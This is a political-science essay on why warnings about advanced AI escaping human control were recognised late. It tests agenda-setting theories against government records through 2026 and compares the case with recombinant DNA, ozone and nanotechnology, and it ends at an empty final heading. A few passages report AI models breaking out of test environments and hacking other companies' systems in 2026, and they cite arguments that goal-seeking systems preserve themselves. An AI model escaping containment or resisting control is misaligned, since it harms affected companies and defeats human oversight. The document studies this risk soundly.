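# Testing agenda-setting explanations of why AI risk was recognised late

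## What was recognised late, and which theories claim to explain it

AI risk is the risk that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems escape human control or cause a catastrophe. It does not include bias, job loss or accidents with today's products. Mathematicians published warnings about AI risk from the 1950s on, but AI researchers, the press and governments gave it sustained attention only decades later. Political scientists study how some problems come to occupy decision-makers while others wait, a process they call agenda-setting. Two of their well-known theories, the multiple streams framework and the theory of epistemic communities, seem to fit the delay. Critics object that scholars use such theories to retell events whose outcome everyone knows.

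AI risk is recognised when a particular audience starts to treat it as a problem worth sustained attention. AI researchers, other academics, the press and governments are separate audiences, and they may have recognised it at different times.

### The warnings

The worry is older than the computer. Luke Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, began his timeline of early arguments in 1863 with the English writer Samuel Butler, who called on people to destroy every machine before machines gained supremacy over them. In the computer age the main warnings came from four mathematicians:

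- Alan Turing (1951), in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for BBC radio, thought that machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should at some stage "expect the machines to take control".
- Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, warned that a learning machine may act too fast for anyone to intervene, so its makers must check beforehand that the goal they give it is what they truly want and not "a colorful imitation of it".
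- I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reasoned that a machine cleverer than any human could design still better machines, and that this "intelligence explosion" would leave people far behind. They would never need to invent anything again, provided the machine was "docile enough" to tell them how to control it.
- Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years, counted human extinction among the possible results and argued that nobody could reliably confine such a machine.

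Wiener reported that existing draughts-playing machines could beat the person who had programmed them after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. He concluded that their makers no longer had full control of them, because people may not understand what a machine is doing until long after it has done it. In one of his examples, a bottle factory programmed for maximum output bankrupts its owner with unsaleable stock. In another, a machine trained on war games wins on points but sacrifices the nation, because the scoring rules differed from what the country wanted.

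Wiener also reported that many people had "pooh-poohed the dangers" because they believed a machine can produce only what someone put into it, and so must stay subject to its maker. By 1960, then, at least some of the public had heard the warning and rejected it for a reason.

Good's 1965 article fits awkwardly on the list. It opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and it is mainly about a theory of how the brain works. Vinge complained that Good had captured the runaway process without pursuing "its most disturbing consequences". That is fair to the passage Vinge quoted but less fair to Good's work as a whole, which includes earlier and stronger warnings than the 1965 article. In texts that Muehlhauser reproduces, Good wrote in 1959 that the runaway process might end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race, and in 1970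 he called for an association to study the matter and hoped that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980.

Another weakness of Muehlhauser's 2012 chronology is that he compiled it when a small field already existed, and picked out the ideas its members had come to value. One reader objected under the post that he had left out the sceptics. Muehlhauser asked who had criticised these ideas before 1993. Nobody in the discussion named anyone, although Wiener's article would have been a place to start.

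### The signs of recognition

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, according to *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden and colleagues, 2023). The institute's first mission was to build safe advanced AI. Its staff turned to the dangers of such a system only later, at a date Burden and colleagues could not establish. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, later gave the institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion, and cited Good and Vinge. The founding shows that a few people had taken up the subject, but it is poor evidence about any larger audience. In *Our Final Century* (2003), the astronomer Martin Rees still placed Vinge and the futurist Ray Kurzweil "at the very edge (or even beyond) the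 visionary fringe", a judgement that Burden and colleagues call perfectly reasonable given how speculative the arguments then were.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014. According to Burden and colleagues, the book drew a fair amount of media coverage and praise from Bill Gates and Elon Musk, and this publicity "may have contributed" to the growth in research and funding that followed. Their caution is sensible, because deep learning, the training of large neural networks on large amounts of data, had begun to produce striking results in 2012 and could also have caused the growth.

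In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling for research to make AI robust and beneficial, and many AI researchers signed it. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

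### Two theories made for governments

John Kingdon published the multiple streams framework in 1984. According to *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, an issue reaches the agenda when someone joins three streams that otherwise run separately: problems competing for attention, solutions that specialists have worked out, and politics. The chance to join them, called a policy window, is often brief. Policy entrepreneurs, who invest their own time, energy and resources in an issue, help to join the streams while the window is open.

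Peter Haas's *Introduction* to a 1992 special issue of *International Organization* defined an epistemic community as a network of recognised experts who share principles, causal beliefs, tests of validity and a policy aim. Governments facing technical uncertainty turn to such experts, and the experts' account of the problem then shapes how governments see their own interests. Experts who gain positions in national administrations and international secretariats can make that influence last.

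Kingdon and Haas both wanted to explain government policy. Mucciaroni's *The garbage can model and the study of the policy-making process* reports that Kingdon interviewed more than 240 participants in United States federal policy-making, mostly in transport and health. Haas and his contributors asked why states coordinate their policies on matters such as the ozone layer, whaling and nuclear arms. Neither asked why a scientific field takes up a problem. A government has a recognisable agenda, with elections, budgets and officials who decide what comes next, whereas the journal editors, conference committees and funders in a research field each have their own. Anyone who applies Kingdon's framework to AI researchers must therefore first define what "politics" means among them, because a loose definition would make the framework fit almost anything.

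The difficulty is worse for Haas's theory, in which experts advise an uncertain audience from outside it. In the case of AI risk, the people with the most obvious claim to expertise were AI researchers, who were also the audience that had yet to be convinced. *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013) widened the theory to cover experts who persuade non-state actors with decision-making power. That might include companies and funding bodies, but applying it to a whole discipline would stretch it a good deal. Arguably, then, the fairest test of both theories is a case where the audience is a government.

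### Explanation and redescription

Redescription puts known events into a theory's vocabulary without ruling out any other course of events. An example is the claim that little followed Good's appeal of 1970 because "the window had not opened". If AI researchers had founded Good's association that year, an analyst could have said that a window had opened, with Good's articles as the problem, the association as the solution and public unease about computers as the politics. If recognition had come in 1990, the analyst could have cited the end of the Cold War and *Mind Children*, the 1988 book in which the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that intelligent machines threaten human existence. For 2015, the analyst can cite Bostrom's book and deep learning. The window explanation fits all three histories equally well, so learning which of them happened gives no reason to believe that explanation.

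Mucciaroni makes this criticism of Kingdon's model in general and says that the model, at least as a whole, is not falsifiable. An agenda consists by definition of conditions that decision-makers regard as problems, so no condition can reach it without "being a problem". The political environment consists of people with power or influence, so no issue can get serious attention unless "the politics" allowed it. *Recycling the Garbage Can* (Bendor, Moe and Shotts, 2001) had earlier criticised the verbal theory from which Kingdon borrowed, a 1972 account of how universities and similar organisations make decisions. It found that this theory does not provide an adequate foundation for scientific progress. Mucciaroni extends the criticism to Kingdon's version, arguing that it labels events without explaining them.

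Explanations based on epistemic communities can also be fitted to the outcome, because an analyst who chooses the members after the event can nearly always find some experts who held the view that won. Demortain (2017) concludes that the term describes loose sets of experts who circulate knowledge and successfully claim to own it, more than a cohesive group that causes policy change. Cross notes that most studies have examined single cases. A single case in which experts were present and policy changed cannot show whether policy would have changed without them.

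Both theories can still be tested despite the charge of circularity. On Mucciaroni's reading, Kingdon treats a recognised problem, an available solution and favourable politics as necessary conditions, so no issue should reach the agenda while one of the three is missing. This claim is circular only when the sole evidence for favourable politics is that the issue reached the agenda. A researcher can avoid the circularity by measuring each stream separately, using sources that do not depend on the outcome. Mucciaroni proposes a similar remedy, which is to sort problems, solutions and political contexts into types and derive hypotheses about which combinations succeed. Users of the framework have since moved in that direction, and Zohlnhöfer and Herweg's *Alive and Kicking at 40* lists the development of hypotheses among the framework's main advances of the past decade. Haas described a comparison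 that could have counted against his theory, between countries where an expert community was active and countries where it was not.

The length of the delay is a separate difficulty, because windows are short and 63 years passed between Turing's talk and Bostrom's book. Mucciaroni finds Kingdon's model better at explaining when an agenda changes than how or why, because it relies mainly on temporary conditions such as crises, fashions and election results. His examples of long absence are poverty and discrimination against gay people, which stayed off the American agenda for decades because of beliefs that almost everyone took for granted. If a similar belief kept AI risk off the agenda, such as a settled belief that machines do only what people put into them, then the closed window was a result of that belief rather than the underlying cause of the delay.

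An explanation, unlike a redescription, has to rule out some outcomes. Suppose one account allows recognition in any of the seventy years from 1951 to 2020, all equally likely, so that each year has a probability of about 1.4 per cent. A second account allows only ten of those years, also equally likely, so that each has a probability of 10 per cent. If recognition happens in one of those ten years, that result was seven times as probable under the second account as under the first. If it happens in any of the other sixty years, the second account is false, while the first is still not refuted because it allows every year in the range.

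The exclusions also have to be stated before anyone examines the data, because a researcher who already has the results can always choose a ten-year period that fits them. This is hard for AI risk because the broad history is well known, and nobody can now "predict" that a book published in 2014 would attract attention. But a researcher can still write down what articles not yet counted, or programmes and letters not yet read, should contain if a given account is right, and set the rules for deciding what counts as a window or who belongs to a community.

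### Four kinds of evidence

Citation counts show when and how often scholars cited a work, but they are much worse at showing how far those scholars engaged with it. DeLeo and colleagues found 3,459 journal articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited Kingdon's book or the standard summaries of his framework. Two coders then kept only the articles whose abstracts said they applied, tested or examined the framework, which left 334, fewer than one in ten. This rule probably excluded some articles that used the framework without saying so in the abstract. Even so, a rising number of citations to Good or Wiener could consist largely of passing mentions. A flat number is also ambiguous, because scholars who read a warning and thought it foolish seldom cite it.

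News coverage is the natural evidence of what the press paid attention to and, less directly, of what the public did. But it misses interest that never led to a published article. In 1949 *The New York Times* invited Wiener to summarise his views. The essay he wrote, *The Machine Age* (1949), was not published, and it stayed in the archives of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology until an independent scholar, Anders Fernstedt, found it in December 2012. A count of that year's articles would not show that someone at the newspaper had thought the subject worth an invitation.

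Conference programmes show which topics a field's organisers thought worth its members' time, so they are a closer measure of AI researchers' collective attention than citations or news. But a programme does not show whether nobody proposed a missing topic or the organisers rejected it. The choice of conferences also matters. A search confined to AI conferences would miss Turing, who spoke on the radio; Wiener, who first gave his paper as a lecture to a general scientific meeting in Chicago; and Vinge, who addressed a symposium sponsored by NASA.

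Archives, letters and published replies are the only one of the four sources likely to contain people's reasons, so they offer the best hope of telling ignorance from considered rejection. But some of this material is missing from the archives, and some is private. The Turing archive at King's College, Cambridge, holds typescripts of *Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory*, a radio talk that its cataloguers date only to about 1951. A panel on the programme discussed each guest's talk, and its regular members included the mathematician Max Newman and the philosopher Michael Polanyi. Their replies to Turing would be more useful than the talk itself for judging whether the idea was dismissed early, but the catalogue entry lists only the talk. The Extropians mailing list, which started in 1991, carried hundreds of discussions of ideas that Bostrom and Yudkowsky later developed in public.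 Muehlhauser reports that its subscribers had agreed to keep the messages from before 1998 private, and that releasing them would require the consent of everyone who took part.

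## Deciding what counts as recognition, and late compared with what

To explain the delay, a researcher needs a date for recognition, which depends on whose attention they measure and how much attention counts as recognition. Attention can vary widely between groups. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a study of the Swedish debate after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, found that academics led the debate and politicians did not. That debate would therefore be a poor measure of what the Swedish government thought.

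### A threshold for each audience

A usable threshold specifies what to count, what level the count must reach and how long it must stay there. The duration matters because one famous book can keep newspaper coverage high for a month. The levels in the table are examples. They don't come from a theory, so a researcher has to set them before counting anything, and should then repeat the analysis at half and at double each level.

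| Audience | What to count | Example threshold, held for three years running |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | Papers at the main AI conferences | 1 per cent of papers mainly concern AI risk |
| Other academics | Articles about AI in philosophy, law, economics and politics journals | 2 per cent mainly concern AI risk |
| The press | Articles about AI in a fixed set of newspapers | 5 per cent raise AI risk in the headline or first paragraph |
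| Governments | Hearings, bills and rules of one named body | At least one a year mainly concerns AI risk |

Small changes to the rule for what counts as recognition can move its date by years. Suppose the share of a conference's papers about AI risk over seven years is 0.4, 0.6, 1.2, 0.8, 1.1, 1.5 and 2.2 per cent. If a single year at 1 per cent is enough, recognition came in year three. If the share must stay at or above 1 per cent for three years, recognition began in year five. With the three-year requirement kept, lowering the threshold to 0.5 per cent moves the date to year two, and raising it to 2 per cent means recognition has not yet happened. An explanation of late recognition is weak if it works for only one of these dates.

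The thresholds for researchers, other academics and the press are shares of total attention to AI, which do not rise merely because AI becomes popular. But a share can hide growth in coverage. If a newspaper prints 100 articles on AI in one year, 5 of them on AI risk, and some years later prints 2,000, 100 of them on AI risk, it has printed twenty times as many articles on risk while the share stays at 5 per cent. It is better to report both the share and the number of articles. Worry about control can be separated from general coverage, as Fast and Horvitz did for thirty years of *The New York Times*, according to *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026).

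Researchers counting articles also have to separate attention from acceptance. An article that explains a warning in order to reject it gives the warning attention, but doesn't treat it as a problem that deserves more. Such articles belong in a separate category because they are evidence that people knew the argument.

### When governments recognised AI risk

The White House published an early official document on AI risk, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, on 12 October 2016. The report described how an intelligence explosion might leave humans "no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst", but concluded that long-term concerns of this kind "should have little impact on current policy". A keyword search would count this as recognition, but a reader would see that the White House understood the concern and declined to prioritise it.

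Seven weeks later, on 30 November (Senate Commerce Committee, *Commerce Announces First Artificial Intelligence Hearing*, 2016), a Senate subcommittee held the first congressional hearing solely about AI. The chairman, Ted Cruz, spoke in his opening remarks about economic growth, privacy and competition with China (Office of Sen. Ted Cruz, *Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*). He mentioned "potential threats" but not loss of control, although a co-founder of OpenAI was among the five witnesses. Counts of every reference to AI are therefore a poor guide to when politicians recognised AI risk. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) shows such references still rising in the proceedings of the US Congress and the UK Parliament in 2020, but this is mainly evidence of when politicians were interested in AI in general.

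The British government accepted the problem earlier than most governments. Its *National AI Strategy*, published on 22 September 2021, stated that ministers took seriously the long-term risk of "non-aligned" artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that is as capable as people in every area but whose aims do not match theirs. The section on long-term risk fills about two of the document's more than sixty pages. Two years later the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, called an international summit on the dangers of advanced AI.

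In the United States the answer differs between branches of government. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests, and listed the evasion of human control among the dangers. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes a wider shift in the same direction, with the federal government opposing state rules on frontier AI (the most capable models) and international meetings moving from safety to investment and adoption. The executive branch recognised AI risk in 2023 if one year of official action is enough, but not if the rule requires three consecutive years.

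Congress stayed interested for longer. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analysed six Senate Judiciary hearings on the oversight of AI in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Not all of these hearings were about AI risk, since one concerned journalism and another election deepfakes, but at least one in each year was. In July 2023 the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell testified about losing control of advanced systems, and in September 2024 former employees of AI companies testified about the same danger. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a bill which, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, would make developers submit their most powerful models for government testing before selling them. The bill lists loss of control as something to test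 for. By the example threshold, Congress therefore recognised AI risk from 2023, although nobody could have confirmed this before 2025.

Coders need a rule in advance for borderline cases, such as deliberate misuse of AI. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) quotes a framework from Senators Romney, Reed, Moran and King that dealt with AI's possible help in making biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons. A catastrophe caused by such weapons would involve AI, but people would be using the system as they intended, so the framework counts as recognition only if the coder includes deliberate misuse. The same paper quotes Representative Don Beyer saying of experts who fear the end of humanity, "I don't think we can afford to ignore that", which counts on any reading.

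Congressional attention rose steeply in 2026. On 23 July members introduced two relevant bills. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to throttle, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act, which went to two House committees the same day (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026), would require independent audits, incident reports and, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), assessments of catastrophic risk. A month later one of its sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted to add rules on containing models after an incident involving OpenAI and the software company Hugging Face (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

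By 4 December Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, counted three serious frontier AI bills before Congress. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models:

- The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive, with no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
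- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let officials limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities.

Hashim and colleagues also report that a White House body, the SI Force, gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. The executive branch had therefore taken up the subject again. Under a three-year rule, this second period of attention cannot count as recognition before the end of 2028.

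Legislators can give AI risk their attention without agreeing about it or passing laws. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that, as of mid-September, eleven AI bills had passed House committees and none had reached the floor. The same week, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that members had no consensus and that the president still opposed regulation. Members of Congress also don't all think alike. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff wrote of having heard about the existential threat for years, but was not sure that everyone in Congress had.

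If only an enacted law counts, the federal government had not recognised AI risk by early December 2026, but California had. Its legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, which the governor vetoed, and SB 53 in 2025, which became law. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades its developer's control. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) reviewed the law's implementation a year later in *Trust but Verify*. California is a poor guide to other states, though. *Regulating AI* (2026) compared the reports of state AI committees with research on how people and computers interact, and found that the committees gave significantly less attention to unlikely but very harmful scenarios. For American government as a whole, the choice of threshold can move the date of recognition from 2016 to some year after 2026.

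### Three meanings of "delayed"

"Delayed" can mean later than the first warning, which is easy to calculate once someone has chosen the warning. If Congress recognised AI risk in 2023, the delay was 160 years from Butler, 72 from Turing and 30 from Vinge. A long delay is not in itself a puzzle, because nearly every idea takes time to spread and the calculation doesn't provide an expected delay for comparison.

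It can also mean later than the evidence justified. This is what people usually have in mind when they call the delay a failure, and it rests on an assumption that the first meaning does not need: that the warnings deserved belief when their authors made them. Again with 2023 as the date of recognition, the length of the delay depends on when the case became good enough:

- If Wiener's argument from working machines was sufficient in 1960, Congress was 63 years late.
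- If the case became adequate only in 2008, when the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost any goal-seeking system would tend to preserve itself and acquire resources, the delay was 15 years.
- If it took the incidents of 2026, Congress was three years early. In those incidents, as Representative Sara Jacobs put it in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems".

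Finally, "late" can mean later than comparable risks were recognised. This meaning provides the expected value that the first lacks and does not require anyone to judge the warnings, but it does require a defensible choice of cases.

### Whether the early warnings deserved belief

There were substantial reasons to doubt the early warnings. As Burden and colleagues point out, Turing admitted in 1950 that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature" for the view that machines could think. Some warnings also came with forecasts that failed. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not appear within the twentieth century. Similarly, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted in 1957 that computers would beat people at chess within a decade, but it took forty years, according to the 2016 White House report. Someone reading Good in 2000 had fair grounds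 for discounting his warning as well as his timetable.

The 2016 White House report estimated that human-level general AI was at least decades away. It also argued that near-term government policy should be almost exactly the same whether or not the fears were justified. The Future of Life Institute reported that the computer scientist Oren Etzioni made a similar argument at a government conference that year, saying that there was ample time to deal with general AI later and that current effort should go to jobs and privacy.

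Some philosophers think the case is still inadequate. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) disputes recent versions of the argument that advanced AI systems would seek power over people, and concludes that there is more policy interest than the arguments support. If that is right, recognition in 2023 was premature, and there is no delay of the second kind to explain.

On the other side, the central arguments did not depend on the forecasts. Wiener's warning about badly chosen goals applies whenever someone builds a fast learning machine, and Good's mistake about the date does not weaken it. A small chance of human extinction can also justify some research long before there is good reason to expect extinction. In 1970 Good asked only for an association to study the matter. Even the White House report accepted that some attention to harmful superintelligence was prudent.

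The claim that the right policies were the same either way looks much weaker now. Congress is now considering compulsory shutdown mechanisms, approval before release and limits on the growth of capabilities. Few of these measures would make sense if models posed only the security and privacy problems of 2016. Officials from that year could argue in their defence that nobody could have designed such measures for systems that did not yet exist.

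The incidents of 2026 count against the old reply that a machine can produce only what someone put into it, but they don't settle the dispute, because whether a belief was reasonable depends on what people knew when they held it. A person who guesses a lottery number correctly had no better reason to expect it than anyone else. There is fairly strong evidence that the early warnings deserved study, but much weaker evidence that they deserved belief in 1951 or 1965. A researcher who uses the second meaning of delay should state the date at which the evidence supposedly became sufficient, and show how the result changes with other dates.

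### Three risks for comparison

**Recombinant DNA** is genetic material made by joining pieces from different organisms, a technique that became practical in 1973. That September, a letter in *Science*, written on behalf of biologists at a conference, asked for a study of the hazards. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments. The available evidence was thin, since nobody had come to harm, but they feared that bacteria carrying new genes, for instance from tumour viruses, might infect people. The expert network was largely the people doing the experiments, so they could stop without waiting for a government. They met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to agree on precautions, and in June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines for the research it funded. It began to relax them within a few years, as experience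 made the original fears look exaggerated.

**Ozone loss** became a public issue after June 1974, when the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a paper on chlorofluorocarbons, the gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators. They argued that sunlight breaks these gases apart in the stratosphere, freeing chlorine that destroys ozone. Their evidence came from laboratory chemistry and measurements of the gases in the air; nobody had yet observed the loss. The experts were atmospheric chemists with allies in American agencies and the United Nations Environment Programme, and Haas treats them as an epistemic community. The United States banned most uses in spray cans in 1978. British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in May 1985, and governments agreed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. Here too the length of the delay depends on the threshold chosen. It was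 four years to the first American ban and thirteen to the treaty.

**Self-replicating nanotechnology** is the case in which the warning failed. In *Engines of Creation* (1986) the engineer Eric Drexler warned that microscopic machines able to copy themselves might consume the living world, a scenario later called "grey goo". Molecular machinery can copy itself, as it does in living cells, but nobody had built an artificial machine that could. Drexler co-founded a small organisation, the Foresight Institute, the same year, but few chemists joined the cause, and the Nobel laureate Richard Smalley argued that the proposed machines were impossible. The danger did receive attention for a while. The computer scientist Bill Joy raised it in *Wired* in April 2000, and in 2003 Congress passed a law ordering a study that was to cover self-replicating machines. In 2004 Britain's Royal Society and Royal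 Academy of Engineering found no evidence in the scientific literature that such machines were possible, and Drexler and a co-author wrote that molecular manufacturing would not need them. Concern then moved to more ordinary questions, such as whether very small particles are toxic.

If a single official act were enough, nanotechnology would count as a recognised risk because of the 2003 law. Press coverage is harder to classify, since newspapers discussed grey goo on and off from 2000 to 2004, which might satisfy a three-year rule. A researcher could lengthen the period to five years, but would then have to use five years for AI risk as well.

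Recombinant DNA took three years to go from first warning to first official rule, and ozone loss took four. AI risk took 72 years, from Turing's talk to Biden's order, which is very late by this measure. But the comparison is not quite fair, because biologists were already joining genes and factories were already making chlorofluorocarbons when the warnings appeared, whereas Turing and Good wrote about machines that nobody knew how to build. We could instead count from when the relevant technology existed. Burden and colleagues describe language models such as GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, as the first to approach general-purpose systems. Counting from then, AI risk also took about three years. That starting point is debatable, and a different one would change the result, but much of the apparent lateness may come from how early the warnings were.

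### Selection on the outcome

Researchers select on the outcome when they choose cases because the event they want to explain occurred. This is tempting here because recognised risks leave behind far more evidence, such as committees, treaties and memoirs, than neglected ones do. Any feature the recognised risks share then looks like a cause, even if neglected risks have it just as often.

An invented example shows how strong the illusion can be. Of 40 warnings about new technologies, 10 gained recognition, and 9 of those 10 had an active network of experts behind them. An analyst who studied only these 10 would conclude that networks matter a great deal. But 27 of the 30 warnings that failed also had networks. The success rate was therefore 25 per cent both with a network (9 of 36) and without one (1 of 4). The network made no difference, and nobody could have discovered this from the successes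 alone.

Nanotechnology serves the same purpose on a small scale. Its history resembles that of early AI risk: a popular book, a small non-profit organisation, prominent people who took up the cause and many specialists who did not. The nanotechnology warning still failed to gain lasting recognition, so those features cannot have been enough by themselves. They may have helped, but one pair of cases cannot show how much.

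Successful cases can still test a theory that says some condition is necessary for recognition, as Kingdon's does on Mucciaroni's reading. A single risk recognised without that condition refutes the theory. Showing that the condition made recognition more likely requires failures as well as successes.

Failed warnings are hard to find because the most neglected ones are forgotten. The warnings about nanotechnology are an exception because they are famous. A researcher can partly solve this problem by starting from a list written before the outcomes were clear. Bostrom published one in 2002, in a paper on ways humanity might become extinct, and it included misused nanotechnology, engineered diseases, asteroid impacts and badly programmed superintelligence. Tracing every entry forward from that year would prevent the researcher from leaving out the warnings that failed. The list has its own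 bias, since one philosopher with an early interest in AI chose the entries, so a second list from a different kind of author, such as an insurer or a government's risk office, would be a useful check.

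## Turning the multiple streams framework into predictions that can fail

In Kingdon's account, a solution may exist for years before anyone finds a problem to attach it to. He rejected the idea that an official notices a problem, civil servants work out the options and the official picks the best one. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), in *Multiple streams analysis*, infer that attention to a problem may last only when decision-makers know that a solution already exists. Applied to AI risk, this gives a definite explanation of the delay, which is that governments ignored the warnings because nobody had offered them anything workable to do.

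### How an issue reaches the agenda

Decision-makers have far more problems than they have time to consider, and on many subjects they haven't settled what they want. They also face ambiguity, meaning that people can understand the same situation in several ways. *Travelling Far and Wide?* (Herweg, Zahariadis and Zohlnhöfer, 2022) gives the example of COVID-19, which was a matter of public health, civil rights, economic policy and globalisation. More information reduces uncertainty, but it does not settle which of these a government thinks it is dealing with. An official can likewise see a new AI model as an export, a weapon, a threat to jobs or a machine that might escape control.

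In the problem stream, people try to persuade decision-makers that some condition is a problem. They can point to an indicator, such as the unemployment rate, to a focusing event, such as a disaster, or to feedback showing that an existing programme has failed. Sudden changes attract more attention than steady levels. As Cairney and Zahariadis explain, people notice when unemployment jumps from 6 to 10 per cent, but pay little attention when it has stood at 10 per cent for years.

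Meanwhile, in the policy stream, specialists float, criticise and amend proposals, often for years. A proposal is more likely to survive if it is technically feasible and affordable, fits the specialists' values and could win political support.

The political stream consists of the government, the legislature, political parties, interest groups and the "national mood". Kingdon used that last term for the mood politicians perceive, which can differ from what opinion polls show.

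A policy window opens when a crisis strikes, an indicator worsens sharply, the government changes or the public mood shifts. Elections and budgets open windows on a known timetable, but disasters do not. A policy entrepreneur then presents an existing proposal as the answer to the current problem or as a good fit for the new government's programme. Most windows close before anyone uses them.

Zohlnhöfer and Herweg restate the core hypothesis of the later literature, that an issue is more likely to reach the agenda when a window opens, all three streams are ready and an entrepreneur is pushing for the change. Herweg and colleagues treat the readiness of the streams as a necessary condition, so a single issue that reached the agenda without it would refute that claim. An open window, however, only improves the chances, and one that closes without result doesn't refute the hypothesis. To test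 the effect of windows, a researcher has to compare how often agendas change during them with how often they change at other times.

### What a researcher has to observe

The middle column of the table follows the conditions that Herweg and colleagues set for governments. The right-hand column lists evidence that would make the test circular or too easy to pass.

| Part of the hypothesis | What the researcher must find | What is not enough |
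|---|---|---|
| Problem stream ready | An indicator, focusing event or feedback, and a decision-maker who called it a problem | A published warning that no decision-maker took up |
| Policy stream ready | At least one written proposal that specialists thought workable and affordable | A general call for something to be done |
| Political stream ready | A named minister or legislator who backed the proposal and sought a majority for it | A favourable opinion poll |
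| Window open | A change of government or mood, or a dated event that officials treated as urgent | The fact that the issue later reached the agenda |
| Entrepreneur active | A person who spent time, money or reputation promoting the proposal | Fame, or credit in a later memoir |

The White House report of October 2016 fails the first of these tests. It acknowledged the danger but rejected it as a problem for current policy, so the problem stream was not ready, at least in that part of the executive branch.

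### The charge that windows appear after the event

In 2016 Michael Jones and colleagues reviewed 1,933 articles that cited the framework's founding works. Only 311, about one in six, applied the framework in a meaningful way. DeLeo and colleagues quote the review's main complaint about these applications, that analysts use the same vocabulary but "do not all share the same definition of concepts". Studies that define the same terms differently cannot be combined to test the framework.

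For example, even the framework's leading users define a window differently. Cairney and Zahariadis write that a window can open when a solution becomes more acceptable. Herweg and colleagues, who include Zahariadis, allow windows to open only in the problem and political streams. The invention of a reliable way to test AI models for dangerous behaviour could therefore open a window under the first definition, but under the second it could only help someone use a window that had opened for another reason.

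Cairney and Zahariadis also report a more serious criticism, which they credit to the political scientist Paul Sabatier among others. Windows seem to appear as a "deus ex machina in ex post argumentation", meaning that researchers seem to bring them in after the event to rescue an explanation. Cairney and Zahariadis accept that users of the framework have not fully explained how anyone knows a window has opened.

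The British *National AI Strategy* of September 2021, in which ministers took the long-term risk seriously, shows how tempting it is to identify a policy window in hindsight. Zahariadis once proposed measuring the political stream in Britain by the ideology of the governing party, but Conservatives had led the government since 2010, so a change of party can't explain the timing. An analyst determined to find a window could still point to the pandemic, which had made ministers think about catastrophes, or to the release of GPT-3 in 2020. Either suggestion might be right, but choosing one after the event would redescribe what happened without testing the framework.

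Defenders of the framework reply that the criticism is out of date. An international network of scholars now shares a set of hypotheses, and in 2024 DeLeo and colleagues published a guide that collects definitions, hypotheses for each part of the framework and advice on measurement. Zohlnhöfer and Herweg concede that scholars can still use the framework to tell stories, but say those who do "cannot claim that they cannot do better".

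This is a good answer to the claim that nobody can test the framework, but it does not show that many people will. In *Kingdon's multiple streams framework*, Cairney (2024) expects the added direction and rigour to appeal to a small core of scholars and not to the large number on the periphery. Writing a hypothesis down also does not always make it testable. One of the five hypotheses that Cairney and Zahariadis propose is that entrepreneurs do better when they are persistent, have access to power and build coalitions through "successful framing strategies". Persistence and access can be measured beforehand, but success in framing cannot, because the evidence for it is usually that the entrepreneur succeeded.

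### The framework applied to American AI policy

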